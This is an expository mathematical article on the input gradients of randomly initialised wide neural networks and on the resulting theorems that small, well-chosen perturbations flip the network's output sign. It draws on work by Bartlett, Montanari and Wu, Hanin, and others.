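# Input gradients of wide neural networks at random initialisation, and what they imply for sensitivity to small perturbations

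## Random networks, input gradients and sign changes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, software sets the weights to random numbers, so the network computes an arbitrary function of its input. For almost any input to this untrained network, a small, well-chosen change turns a positive output negative, while a random change of the same size has almost no effect. This property is better known in trained networks, but since 2020 several groups of mathematicians and computer scientists have proved versions of it for untrained ones. Their main tool is the input gradient, the vector of rates at which the output changes with each coordinate of the input.

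### Networks and their random starting state

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to the sum. Practical networks usually also add a constant, called a bias, to the sum, but most of the theory leaves it out. The most common activation function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, σ(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

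In a fully connected network the neurons sit in layers, and every neuron takes all the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. Write x for the input, a vector of d numbers, and W₁, …, W_{L+1} for the matrices of weights. The network computes

h₀ = x,  h_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1}) for ℓ = 1, …, L,  f(x) = W_{L+1} h_L,

where σ acts on each coordinate separately. The L layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Their number L is the depth of the network, and the number m of neurons in a hidden layer is its width. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) counts depth this way too, but many research papers count the output layer as well, so that their "two-layer network" has one hidden layer. The output f(x) is a single number, and its sign sorts inputs into two classes.

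Random initialisation means drawing every weight independently, here from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer (d for the first layer, m for the later ones). *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (2026) describes this scaling as a popular choice, usually called LeCun initialisation. Dividing by n keeps a neuron's sum from growing with the width of the layer. The sum w₁h₁ + … + w_n h_n has n independent random terms, and for given inputs h its variance is ‖h‖²/n, the average of the squared inputs, so inputs of size about 1 give a sum of size about 1. With weights of variance 1 the sum would be √n times larger, and in a network of width 10,000 each further hidden layer would inflate the signal roughly a hundredfold. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats the division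 as necessary for wide networks. The Gaussian shape matters much less, because according to the same book, replacing it with another distribution of equal mean and variance makes a difference that shrinks like 1/width.

Inputs need a scale too, and the convention is ‖x‖ = √d, which gives the coordinates of x a typical size of 1. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) points out that, for ReLU networks without biases, none of these scales affects the ratio between the size of an input and the size of the change that flips the sign of f. Since σ(αt) = ασ(t) for positive α, multiplying a layer's weights by α multiplies f by α everywhere and moves no sign change.

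With other activation functions, a random network can be insensitive to small perturbations. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, give the example of a shifted ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t − 1), with an input much shorter than √d. With high probability, every hidden neuron then receives a sum far below 1 and outputs zero, so a small change to the input has no effect on the network's output.

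### The input gradient

The input gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives ∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d, with the weights held fixed. Training uses the gradient of an error measure with respect to the weights, with the data held fixed. The two are easy to confuse because backpropagation computes both, but they differ in length. For a network with d = 784 and one hidden layer of width m = 1,000, the input gradient has 784 entries and the weight gradient has 785,000.

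With one hidden layer, hidden weight vectors w₁, …, w_m and output weights a₁, …, a_m, the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = a₁σ′(w₁·x) w₁ + … + a_m σ′(w_m·x) w_m.

The input gradient is a random combination of random vectors, and it depends on x only through the factors σ′(w_i·x). For the ReLU, each factor is 1 or 0, so only the neurons active at x contribute to the gradient.

To first order, the gradient determines how a small step u changes f, since f(x + u) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·u. Among steps of length r, one along the gradient changes this approximation the most, by r‖∇f(x)‖. A step at right angles to the gradient doesn't change it at all.

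### A random linear function

A network with no hidden layers, f(x) = w·x, illustrates most of the subject. Here w has d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d, and the input gradient is w at every point. The distance from x to the nearest sign change depends only on the length of w and the size of w·x.

The length of w is almost deterministic. Let g be a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, so that w = g/√d. The squared length ‖g‖² is a sum of d independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). ‖g‖ is therefore close to √d, with a spread of about 0.7 that does not grow with d. For d = 10,000, ‖g‖ is 100, give or take about one. This is the standard example of concentration, in which a quantity that depends on many independent random numbers, and only a little on each, is rarely far from its typical value.

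*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses a concentration inequality to bound how often ‖g‖ is far from its mean. The probability that ‖g‖ differs from its mean by more than t is at most 2exp(−t²/2), which is about 2 percent for t = 3 and about 3 in 100 million for t = 6. Because the bound decays so fast, a proof can require ‖g‖ to be close to its mean at a very large number of points at once and still have a small total chance of failure.

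After division by √d, the length ‖w‖ is within a few multiples of 1/√d of 1.

For a fixed x with ‖x‖ = √d, the output w·x is Gaussian with mean zero and variance ‖x‖²/d = 1, so it does not concentrate. Its absolute value is below 0.67 half the time and above 2 about one time in twenty. Since ‖w‖ is about 1, the output would be ‖w‖‖x‖ ≈ √d if w and x pointed the same way. It is only of order 1 because a random vector in high dimension is nearly perpendicular to any vector fixed in advance.

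Moving x a distance r along w if the output is negative, or against w if it is positive, moves the output towards zero by r‖w‖. The output changes sign once r exceeds |w·x|/‖w‖, which is typically about 1 for an input of length √d. For MNIST's 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, d = 784 and √d = 28, so the step is about 3.6 percent of the input's length. For d = 1,000,000 it would be 0.1 percent.

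No direction flips the sign with a step shorter than |w·x|/‖w‖, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a step u changes the output by at most ‖w‖‖u‖. This minimum length is below 0.1 only when the output is very near zero, which happens in about 8 percent of draws. Daniely and Mehalel use the random linear function in the same way to argue that a distance of order ‖x‖/√d is essentially the smallest one could hope to prove for random networks.

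The output is much less sensitive to a step in a random direction than to one along w. If v is a unit vector drawn independently of w, then v is also nearly perpendicular to w, and w·v has size about ‖w‖/√d. A step of length 1 along v changes the output by about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 784. Flipping the sign takes a step with length of order √d, about as long as the input, and works only if v, rather than −v, points towards the boundary.

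Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the cases between a random direction and the worst-case one, where an adversary picks the best step inside a random k-dimensional subspace. They proved that for linear classifiers the distance to a change of class is then about √(d/k) times the unrestricted distance. When k = 1, the step is in a random direction and the factor is √d, though the constants are wide because w·v can be close to zero by chance. When k is one percent of d, the factor is only 10, so an adversary who controls a small random share of the dimensions keeps much of the advantage over a random step. The result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

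Random networks with hidden layers show the same contrast. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) found that with one hidden layer, |f(x)| is again at most of order 1 and ‖∇f(x)‖ is again of order 1. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) proved that in infinitely wide random networks, the sign of f very probably stays the same as x moves along any fixed direction, and so along a random one, for some constant fraction of its distance √d to the origin.

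### The linearised distance and when it misleads

For a general network the natural counterpart of |w·x|/‖w‖ is the linearised distance

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

The linearised distance needs only the output and the gradient norm at x, which take little compute. It equals the adversarial distance, the length of the shortest step that flips the sign, whenever f is exactly linear near x. If f is nonlinear, the linearised distance can be too small or too large. For example, f(t) = 1.5 + tanh(t) has value 1.5 and slope 1 at t = 0, so the linearised distance is 1.5, but f never drops below 0.5 and its sign never changes. For f(t) = 1 − t² at t = 0.1, the slope is −0.2, and the linearised distance is 4.95 while the true distance is 0.9. The failure is more extreme for the shifted ReLU from earlier, where the output and gradient are both zero and their ratio is undefined.

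What rules out such cases is a bound on how much the gradient changes nearby. Bartlett and colleagues start from the inequality

|f(x + u) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·u| ≤ ‖u‖ · max ‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖,

where the maximum runs over all v no longer than u. Suppose the gradient changes by at most half of its own length within twice the linearised distance of x. A step of length r along the gradient, in the right sense, then moves the output by at least r‖∇f(x)‖/2, so twice the linearised distance is enough to flip the sign. And no step of length r moves the output by more than 1.5 r‖∇f(x)‖, so nothing shorter than two thirds of the linearised distance can flip it. The estimate is right to within a factor of two. This property, that the input gradient barely changes within a given distance, is local linearity, and for a network with hidden layers it needs a proof.

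The ReLU complicates the proof because its slope jumps from 0 to 1, which makes the network's gradient jump too. The inequality above still holds without a smooth gradient, as long as the sum of the jumps is small compared with ‖∇f(x)‖.

### "Adversarial" without correct labels

In the study of trained classifiers, an adversarial example is normally a misclassified input. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* defines it as a misclassified input x′ close to a correctly classified input x with the same true class. An untrained network has learned no task, so its classification of x cannot meaningfully be called correct.

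Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions of adversarial examples in the literature by what they compare the new prediction with: the true label of the changed input, the true label of the original input, or the original prediction. The last of these, "prediction change", fits random networks because it needs no labels. Bubeck and colleagues, for instance, call δ an adversarial perturbation at x if ‖δ‖ is much smaller than ‖x‖ and f(x) and f(x + δ) have opposite signs. Diochnos and colleagues show that a changed prediction amounts to an error if the classifier was right about the original input and small changes don't alter the true label. A theorem about random weights establishes neither condition. It shows that the output's sign is sensitive to small perturbations, so "adversarial" here describes how someone chose the perturbation's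 direction and doesn't imply that the network made an error.

Sensitivity in this sense is nontrivial because a fixed input is near the boundary for most draws of the weights, whereas any function that takes both signs is sensitive at inputs near its boundary. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, contrast this with older results for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube, where any classifier that divides the space into sizeable parts must leave most inputs near a boundary. Those results depend on where the inputs lie. Their own theorem covers any distribution of inputs because the randomness is in the weights, and this includes distributions on which some other classifier would be perfectly robust.

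### The linearity hypothesis of 2014

The question of sensitivity to small perturbations arose from trained networks, when researchers first reported adversarial examples for image classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. A common earlier guess was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, with pockets of wrong answers scattered between the training points.

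Goodfellow and colleagues limited the change to each coordinate instead of the total length of the change. Changing every coordinate of x by ε in the direction of the sign of w_i changes w·x by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The sum grows with the number of coordinates, even though ε stays fixed. With the random weights above, the sum is about 0.8√d, so for d = 784 a change of 0.045 per coordinate moves the output by 1. They then argued that ReLUs and similar units are designed to behave nearly linearly because that makes networks easier to train, and that the same easily computed attack should therefore work on them.

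One step along the signs of the input gradient of the training loss, changing each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate of a trained network on MNIST to 89.4 percent. Adding random noise of the same size during training barely helped, with error rates under the attack of 86.2 and 90.4 percent for two kinds of noise, whereas training on the attack itself reduced it to 17.9 percent. The proposed explanation is that, unlike a step along the gradient signs, zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so in many cases it has essentially no effect.

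Linearity can't be the whole explanation. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) objects that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples, and the formula |w·x|/‖w‖ shows why. If w points along x, the distance to a sign change is ‖x‖, the full length of the input. A short distance requires both approximate linearity and a gradient nearly perpendicular to the input. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) discusses linearity alongside the geometric explanation that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, and notes that both could hold. For a random linear function the two explanations coincide, because x lying near the equator means that w is nearly perpendicular to x.

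Random weights make w nearly perpendicular to any input fixed in advance. Training fits the weights to the data and may undo this, which is one reason for the warning in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) that properties of random networks may not hold in trained ones. At initialisation, the perpendicularity follows almost immediately from the randomness, so the open part of the hypothesis was the linearity. Bubeck and colleagues present their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 proposal for random networks with one hidden layer. Montanari and Wu later relied on a weaker property, showing only that the function is close to linear along the gradient direction.

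## The law of the gradient at a single input

For the random linear function w·x, the input gradient is w itself, a Gaussian vector. A hidden layer turns the gradient into a product of random factors that depend on one another, so its distribution is less obvious. At a single fixed input x, however, the gradient is still exactly a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random scale, apart from a small component along x. In ReLU networks without biases, a closely related argument gives the distribution of the linearised distance |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ at every width and depth.

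### Weights and slopes depend on each other

For one hidden layer, the formula for the gradient is easier to study in matrix form. Let W be the m × d matrix whose rows are the hidden weight vectors w_i, a the vector of output weights, and D the m × m diagonal matrix with the slopes σ′(w_i·x) on its diagonal. Then

∇f(x) = WᵀDa.

For a fixed vector b, each coordinate of Wᵀb is a sum of independent Gaussians with total variance ‖b‖²/d, and different coordinates use different columns of W. So Wᵀb = ‖b‖z/√d, where z has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The gradient is WᵀDa, but Da is not fixed, because the slopes in D are functions of W. So, as Montanari and Wu note, treating the gradient as Gaussian once ‖Da‖ is known is at best an approximation until someone bounds the error.

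The error can be large. A ReLU neuron is active only if w_i·x is positive, so the weight vectors that contribute to the gradient all have a positive component along x. Among active neurons, the average of w_i·x is about 0.80 rather than zero. Suppose every output weight equals +1/√m. With d = 784 and m = 10,000, the tempting formula predicts a gradient component along x of about 0.025. The true component is about 1.4, because thousands of small positive contributions add up. With random signs on the output weights, these contributions mostly cancel, and a proof has to use this cancellation.

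### The exact decomposition

Montanari and Wu separate the part of W that determines the slopes from the part that doesn't. Let g = Wx be the vector of the m sums w_i·x that enter the hidden neurons. Since ‖x‖² = d, the entries of g are independent standard Gaussians. Let P = I − xxᵀ/d be the projection that removes a vector's component along x. Then

W = gxᵀ/d + WP.

The matrix D depends on W only through g. The matrix WP is independent of g, because perpendicular projections of a Gaussian vector with independent, equally sized coordinates are independent. Fixing g and a therefore fixes D but leaves WP as random as before, and the formula for a fixed b applies to it without error. The result is

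∇f(x) = α∥ x + α⊥ Pz,

α∥ = (1/d) · [a₁g₁σ′(g₁) + … + a_m g_m σ′(g_m)],

α⊥² = (1/d) · [a₁²σ′(g₁)² + … + a_m²σ′(g_m)²],

where z is a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions, independent of g and a. Fixing the few projections of W that matter and redrawing the rest is Gaussian conditioning, which Montanari and Wu go on to apply to the output after a gradient step.

The part of the gradient along x is much shorter than the orthogonal part. The bracket in α∥ is a sum of m terms with random signs and is of order 1, so α∥x has length of order 1/√d. The bracket in α⊥² is close to the average of σ′(g)² over a standard Gaussian g. For the ReLU this average is 1/2, so the orthogonal part has length close to √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. At d = 784, the part along x is typically no more than a few percent as long as the orthogonal part.

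For the ReLU, tσ′(t) = σ(t), so the bracket in α∥ is the output f(x). The component of the gradient along x therefore contains the same information as the output.

In a deeper network, the gradient is W₁ᵀη, where η contains all the factors from the first layer's slopes up to the output. Montanari and Wu show that η depends on W₁ only through W₁x, so the same decomposition holds for any depth and activation function, with α⊥ = ‖η‖/√d. They also prove that, at fixed depth and under mild conditions on the activation function, ‖η‖ converges to a positive constant as d and the widths grow.

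### A Gaussian with a random scale

Given α⊥, the part of the gradient orthogonal to x is exactly Gaussian at any width, including m = 1, so the result does not require a central limit theorem. For example, a network with a single ReLU neuron has gradient a₁w₁ when the neuron is active and zero otherwise, and the part of a₁w₁ orthogonal to x is a₁ times a Gaussian vector. Adding neurons makes the scale α⊥ less random.

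For the ReLU with Gaussian output weights, the remaining randomness is easy to compute. Write a_i = b_i/√m with b_i standard Gaussian, and let ξ_i be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if not. Then

d·α⊥² = (1/m) · [b₁²ξ₁ + … + b_m²ξ_m].

Each term b_i²ξ_i has mean 1/2. The fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3, so the square of each term has mean 3 · 1/2 = 3/2, and the variance of each term is 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. The average of m such terms has mean 1/2 and variance 5/(4m). Dividing the variance by the squared mean gives a relative variance of 5/m.

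Excess kurtosis is the usual measure of how far a distribution's tails depart from Gaussian ones. It is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. For a Gaussian multiplied by an independent random scale, it equals three times the relative variance of the squared scale. A coordinate of the gradient in any direction orthogonal to x therefore has excess kurtosis 15/m, which is 15 for a single neuron, 0.15 for a hundred and 0.015 for a thousand. With a thousand neurons, a histogram of the coordinate would be hard to tell from a Gaussian one.

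The constant 5 depends on how the output weights are drawn. Bubeck and colleagues use output weights of ±1/√m, so only the number of active neurons varies, and the same calculation gives a relative variance of 1/m and an excess kurtosis of 3/m. With Gaussian output weights and no activation function, these become 2/m and 6/m.

The coordinates also share the scale α⊥, so they all tend to be large when it is large. Although they are uncorrelated, they are therefore independent only in the limit of infinite width. This matters little for most purposes, because the scale affects the gradient's length but not its direction.

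### How far the norm strays

An upper limit on the length of the step that flips the sign requires a lower limit on the gradient norm. Bubeck and colleagues get one by discarding the component along x, which can only shorten the vector. What remains is a Gaussian vector in d − 1 dimensions times the scale. Its squared length involves a sum of d − 1 squared Gaussians, which has a chi-squared distribution, and a standard concentration inequality for that distribution gives, with probability at least 1 − γ,

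‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ (1 − 5√(log(2/γ)/d)) · √(average of σ′(g_i)² over the m neurons).

The average under the root is itself random. Bernstein's inequality bounds the deviation of a sum of independent terms whose moments do not grow too fast. It keeps this average within about √(log(1/γ)/m) of its mean, up to a constant factor. For the ReLU, where the average is just the share of active neurons, the combined bound is

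‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ √(1/2 − √(2 log(4/γ)/m) · (1 + √(log(1/γ)/m))) · (1 − 5√(log(4/γ)/d)).

With d = 784, m = 1,000 and a failure probability γ of 1 percent, the lower bound is about 0.35. This is cautious, since under the exact distribution with the paper's output weights, the norm falls below about 0.66 in 1 percent of draws. For d below about 150, the bound is negative at this γ and gives no information. Its strength is that it remains a positive constant even when γ is exponentially small in the smaller of d and m, as proofs that check very many points at once require.

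Montanari and Wu need a limit in the other direction, because their step is a fixed multiple of the gradient and a long gradient would make it a long step. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ C(1 + log(1/δ)/√d)(1 + 1/√(mδ)),

where C depends only on the activation function. The bound covers functions whose slope grows like a power of t, but it deteriorates much faster as δ shrinks. Once δ is below 1/m the last factor begins to grow like 1/√(mδ), so this estimate could not support a union over exponentially many points.

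### Coin flips in place of activation patterns

In a bias-free ReLU network of any depth, the gradient (written as a row) is

W_{L+1}D_L W_L ⋯ D₁W₁,

where D_ℓ is now a mask, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron in layer ℓ and a 0 for every inactive one. Each mask depends on the weights of its own layer and of all the layers below. Bartlett and colleagues show that these dependences have no effect on the distribution of the product. One can replace every mask entry by an independent fair coin flip, drawn without looking at the weights, and the gradient at x has exactly the same distribution as before.

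The proof relies on a symmetry. If the weights are independent and their distribution is symmetric about zero, reversing the signs of all the incoming and outgoing weights of a hidden neuron gives a network that is exactly as likely as the original. The two reversals cancel in the product W_{ℓ+1}D_ℓW_ℓ, so for a given mask entry the neuron contributes the same amount as before. But the neuron's input sum changes sign, so its mask entry switches between 0 and 1. Both values of the mask entry are therefore equally likely for the same products of incoming and outgoing weights.

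In symbols, let S be a diagonal matrix of random signs and h the input sums of the layer. Then

(W_{ℓ+1}S) · D(Sh) · (SW_ℓ) = W_{ℓ+1} · D(Sh) · W_ℓ,

because diagonal matrices commute and S² is the identity. The mask D(Sh) is now a row of coin flips, whatever h is.

Switching one neuron on or off also changes the inputs of every later layer, and so may change their masks. Bartlett and colleagues handle this by induction on the number of layers. The later masks act like coin flips for any nonzero output of the first hidden layer, by the result for a shorter network. The first mask's influence on them therefore does not affect the argument, and the sign reversal then covers the first layer.

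Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved an earlier form that also allows random biases with a symmetric distribution. They fix the weights and reverse the signs at random. Each pattern of masks and leftover signs then comes from exactly one choice of reversals, so all patterns are equally likely. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) restates the result in terms of dropout. At one input, a random ReLU network has the same output distribution as a deep linear network in which each hidden neuron is deleted with probability 1/2.

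With Gaussian weights in the first layer, the direction of the gradient follows at once. Let v be the product of everything to the left of W₁, with coin flips for masks. It is independent of W₁, so the formula for a fixed vector applies and the gradient has the distribution of

‖v‖z/√d

in all d coordinates. The tempting formula from the one-layer case turns out to be exactly right for the ReLU, with no exception for the direction of x. It failed in the earlier example because output weights that are all positive are not symmetric about zero. The length and direction of a Gaussian vector z are independent, so the direction of the gradient is uniform on the unit sphere and independent of its norm.

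Apart from the sign symmetry, the last step uses only the fact that rotating the input space leaves the first layer's distribution unchanged. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) relies on a similar rotation-invariant first layer and allows any layered network after it.

### The norm in deeper networks

Coin flips also make the norm easy to follow through the layers. Start from the output end. Masking the output weights leaves a vector whose squared length has mean 1/2 and relative variance 5/m, by the calculation for one hidden layer. Multiplying by the next weight matrix produces a fresh Gaussian vector, and masking that vector repeats the calculation. Each hidden layer thus multiplies the squared length by an independent factor with mean 1/2 and relative variance 5/m. The first weight matrix contributes a last factor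 ‖z‖²/d, with mean 1 and relative variance 2/d. For independent factors the quantities "1 + relative variance" multiply, so ‖∇f(x)‖² has mean 2^(−L) and relative variance

(1 + 5/m)^L · (1 + 2/d) − 1.

With one hidden layer, m = 1,000 and d = 784, the relative variance of the squared norm is 0.0076, and the norm varies by about 4 percent around 0.71. More neurons cannot reduce the norm's variation below about 2.5 percent, because the term 2/d depends only on the input dimension. With twenty hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the relative variance is about 1.7. The squared norm's standard deviation then exceeds its mean, so the squared norm is no longer concentrated around its mean.

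The distribution of the gradient's squared norm depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width. The logarithm of the squared norm is a sum of independent contributions, one from each layer. Hanin and Nica proved that the logarithm of a closely related quantity, the squared length of a ReLU network's derivative in a fixed direction, is close to Gaussian, with variance about 5 times the sum of 1/width over the layers. The Les Houches lectures reach the same variance per layer, 5/m for width m, by computing fourth moments of the neurons' input sums. Both works use weights of variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. ReLU halves the squared norm on average at each layer, and this choice cancels the halving without changing the relative variance.

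Given ‖v‖, the output is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖v‖, so, like a gradient coordinate, it has a random, roughly log-normal scale. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) finds that such a mixture fits the simulated outputs of finite networks very closely. Greater width makes the distribution more Gaussian, and greater depth makes its tails heavier. *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019) examines the outputs for a single MNIST image over a million random draws of networks with hidden layers of n and 2n neurons. The outputs became less Gaussian as n fell, in agreement with the paper's theory. The formulas above give an excess kurtosis of about 22.5/n for the ReLU version of that experiment.

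### The linearised distance

A bias-free ReLU network satisfies f(αx) = αf(x) for positive α. Differentiating with respect to α at α = 1 gives

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x.

The ratio f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ equals u·x, where u = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖. Since u is uniform on the unit sphere and x is a fixed vector of length √d, the ratio has the distribution of √d times one coordinate of a uniform random unit vector.

This distribution does not depend on m or L. The factor 2^(−L), the heavy tails of narrow networks and the random scale all cancel because they multiply the output and the gradient equally. A random linear function has exactly the same distribution because its gradient's direction is also uniform. The only exception is when every neuron in some hidden layer is inactive, which makes f(x) and the gradient both zero. The probability of this is at most L/2^m, which is less than one in a hundred trillion for ten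 layers of 50 neurons.

One coordinate of a uniform unit vector, multiplied by √d, has mean zero and variance exactly 1. Its excess kurtosis is −6/(d + 2), or −0.008 at d = 784, so for any realistic input it is practically a standard normal variable. The linearised distance is its absolute value, with a median of about 0.67 and a 99th percentile of about 2.6. For common image sizes, these distances are the following shares of the input's length:

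| Input | d | Length √d | Median linearised distance, share of length | 99th percentile, share of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 greyscale image | 784 | 28 | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| 32 × 32 colour image | 3,072 | 55 | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 388 | 0.17% | 0.66% |

The exact law is much sharper than separate bounds on the output and the gradient. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

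|f(x)| ≤ c·2^L·√log(1/δ) and ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ 2^(−(L+1)),

for a constant c and layers that are not too narrow. To get the bound on the gradient, they first show that at least a third of the neurons in each layer very probably stay active. After deleting the inactive ones, they show that each remaining Gaussian matrix shrinks the vector by at most a factor of two. Dividing one bound by the other limits the linearised distance to a multiple of 2^(2L+1), which is 2,048 for five hidden layers, although its true distribution does not change with depth at all. Their theorem concerns networks of fixed depth, so a constant of this size does no harm there. For a numerical estimate, the exact law is the one to use.

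Other activation functions change the constant, and the identity f(x) = ∇f(x)·x no longer holds. With one wide hidden layer, f(x) is close to a Gaussian whose variance is the mean of σ(g)², and the squared gradient norm is close to the mean of σ′(g)², where g is standard Gaussian. The median linearised distance is then about 0.67 times the square root of the ratio of these means. For σ = tanh, the means are about 0.394 and 0.464, which gives a distance of about 0.62. The order ‖x‖/√d also holds for random convolutional networks, for which Daniely and Mehalel prove that a single gradient step of that order flips the output's sign.

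The linearised distance uses the gradient at only one point, and the distribution of ∇f(x) at a single x does not determine whether the network is locally linear there. In an extreme counterexample, Bartlett and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with at least d³ hidden layers and suitable widths, with probability at least 0.9 the output has the same sign at every nonzero input. The median linearised distance in such a network is still 0.67, but the gradient changes so quickly that following it never leads to a sign change.

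## Gaussian limits for gradients across many inputs

The gradient at a single input is a Gaussian vector with a random scale, but this does not specify how the gradients at two inputs are related. That relation determines whether the gradient still points roughly the same way after a small step, and whether one perturbation can work on many inputs. As its hidden layers widen, a random network approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The mean is zero here, so the covariances determine the whole distribution, including how the gradients vary from input to input.

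### Why wide networks become Gaussian processes

With one hidden layer, the output is

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x),

a sum of m independent random functions, each with a size of about 1/√m. For any finite set of inputs, the central limit theorem makes the outputs jointly Gaussian as m grows. Their covariance, the kernel, is K(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x)σ(w·x′)], where w is a single hidden weight vector. The sums w·x and w·x′ are themselves jointly Gaussian, with variance 1 and covariance x·x′/d = cos θ, where θ is the angle between the inputs. For the ReLU, the average works out to

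K(x, x′) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / (2π),

which is 1/2 for identical inputs and 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16 for orthogonal ones.

In a deeper network, the kernel of each layer determines the next. Start with K₁(x, x′) = x·x′/d and set

K_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = E[σ(u)σ(v)],

where u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances K_ℓ(x, x) and K_ℓ(x′, x′), and covariance K_ℓ(x, x′). After L hidden layers, K_{L+1} is the kernel K of the output.

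The central limit theorem does not apply directly to deeper networks, because neurons in later layers share their inputs and so depend on one another. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, handles this by first conditioning on the hidden layers. If the output weights are Gaussian, f is then exactly Gaussian, and the covariance of f(x) and f(x′) is the average of h_k(x)h_k(x′) over the neurons k of the last hidden layer. At finite width this average is random, so the network is a mixture of Gaussian processes. Hanin proves by induction that averages of this kind converge to constants as width grows. The neurons in a layer are independent given the layer below, so they depend on one another only through fluctuations of similar averages in that lower layer, which vanish by the previous step of the induction.

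The weights need not be Gaussian. Hanin shows this by replacing a layer's weights with Gaussian ones, starting with those from one neuron in the layer below and continuing through all m neurons. Because the means and variances match, each replacement changes the average of a smooth function of the outputs by only about m^(−3/2), so all m together change it by about m^(−1/2). The theorem requires weights with finite moments, Gaussian biases if there are any, and an activation function, such as the ReLU, whose derivative grows at most polynomially.

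### The covariance of the gradient

Suppose the limiting process G is differentiable. Its partial derivative ∂G(x)/∂xᵢ is the limit of [G(x + εeᵢ) − G(x)]/ε, where eᵢ is the unit vector along coordinate i. Each such quotient is a linear combination of jointly Gaussian values, so the derivatives are jointly Gaussian with each other and with G. The covariance of two quotients is a second difference of K, and letting ε shrink gives

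Cov(∂G(x)/∂xᵢ, ∂G(x′)/∂x′ⱼ) = ∂²K(x, x′)/∂xᵢ∂x′ⱼ.

For the random linear function, K(x, x′) = x·x′/d. The mixed derivative is 1/d when i = j and zero otherwise. It doesn't depend on the two inputs because the gradient is the same vector everywhere. For ReLU networks without biases, which have a kink at x = 0, the formula holds at any nonzero inputs, according to *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023).

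With one hidden layer of ReLUs, differentiating K gives the d × d matrix of covariances between ∇f(x) and ∇f(x′):

[(π − θ) I + sin θ (bbᵀ − ccᵀ)] / (2πd),

where b and c are unit vectors along x + x′ and x − x′. The second term acts only in the plane that contains the two inputs. In the other d − 2 directions, matching coordinates of the two gradients have covariance (π − θ)/(2πd), and different coordinates are uncorrelated. At x = x′ the matrix becomes I/(2d), in agreement with the single-input law.

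### What convergence of the gradient requires

Hanin's theorem shows that the network's values converge, but this does not imply that its gradients do. For example, the functions sin(mt)/m shrink to zero as m grows, while their slopes, cos(mt), keep oscillating between −1 and 1. The theorem's proof also shows that, on a bounded set of inputs, the network's Lipschitz constant very probably stays below a bound that does not depend on the width. This does not guarantee that the gradients converge either, because the Lipschitz constants of sin(mt)/m are also bounded independently of m.

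Fixing the hidden layers again shows what is missing. The gradient is linear in the output weights, just as the output is, so it too is conditionally Gaussian. Its conditional covariance is the average over the last hidden layer of

∂h_k(x)/∂xᵢ · ∂h_k(x′)/∂x′ⱼ,

and the gradients converge in distribution if this average tends to the mixed derivative of K. With one hidden layer the terms are independent, so the law of large numbers is enough, even for the ReLU. In a deeper network, each term contains products of weights and slopes from several layers, and the slopes depend on the same weights that they multiply.

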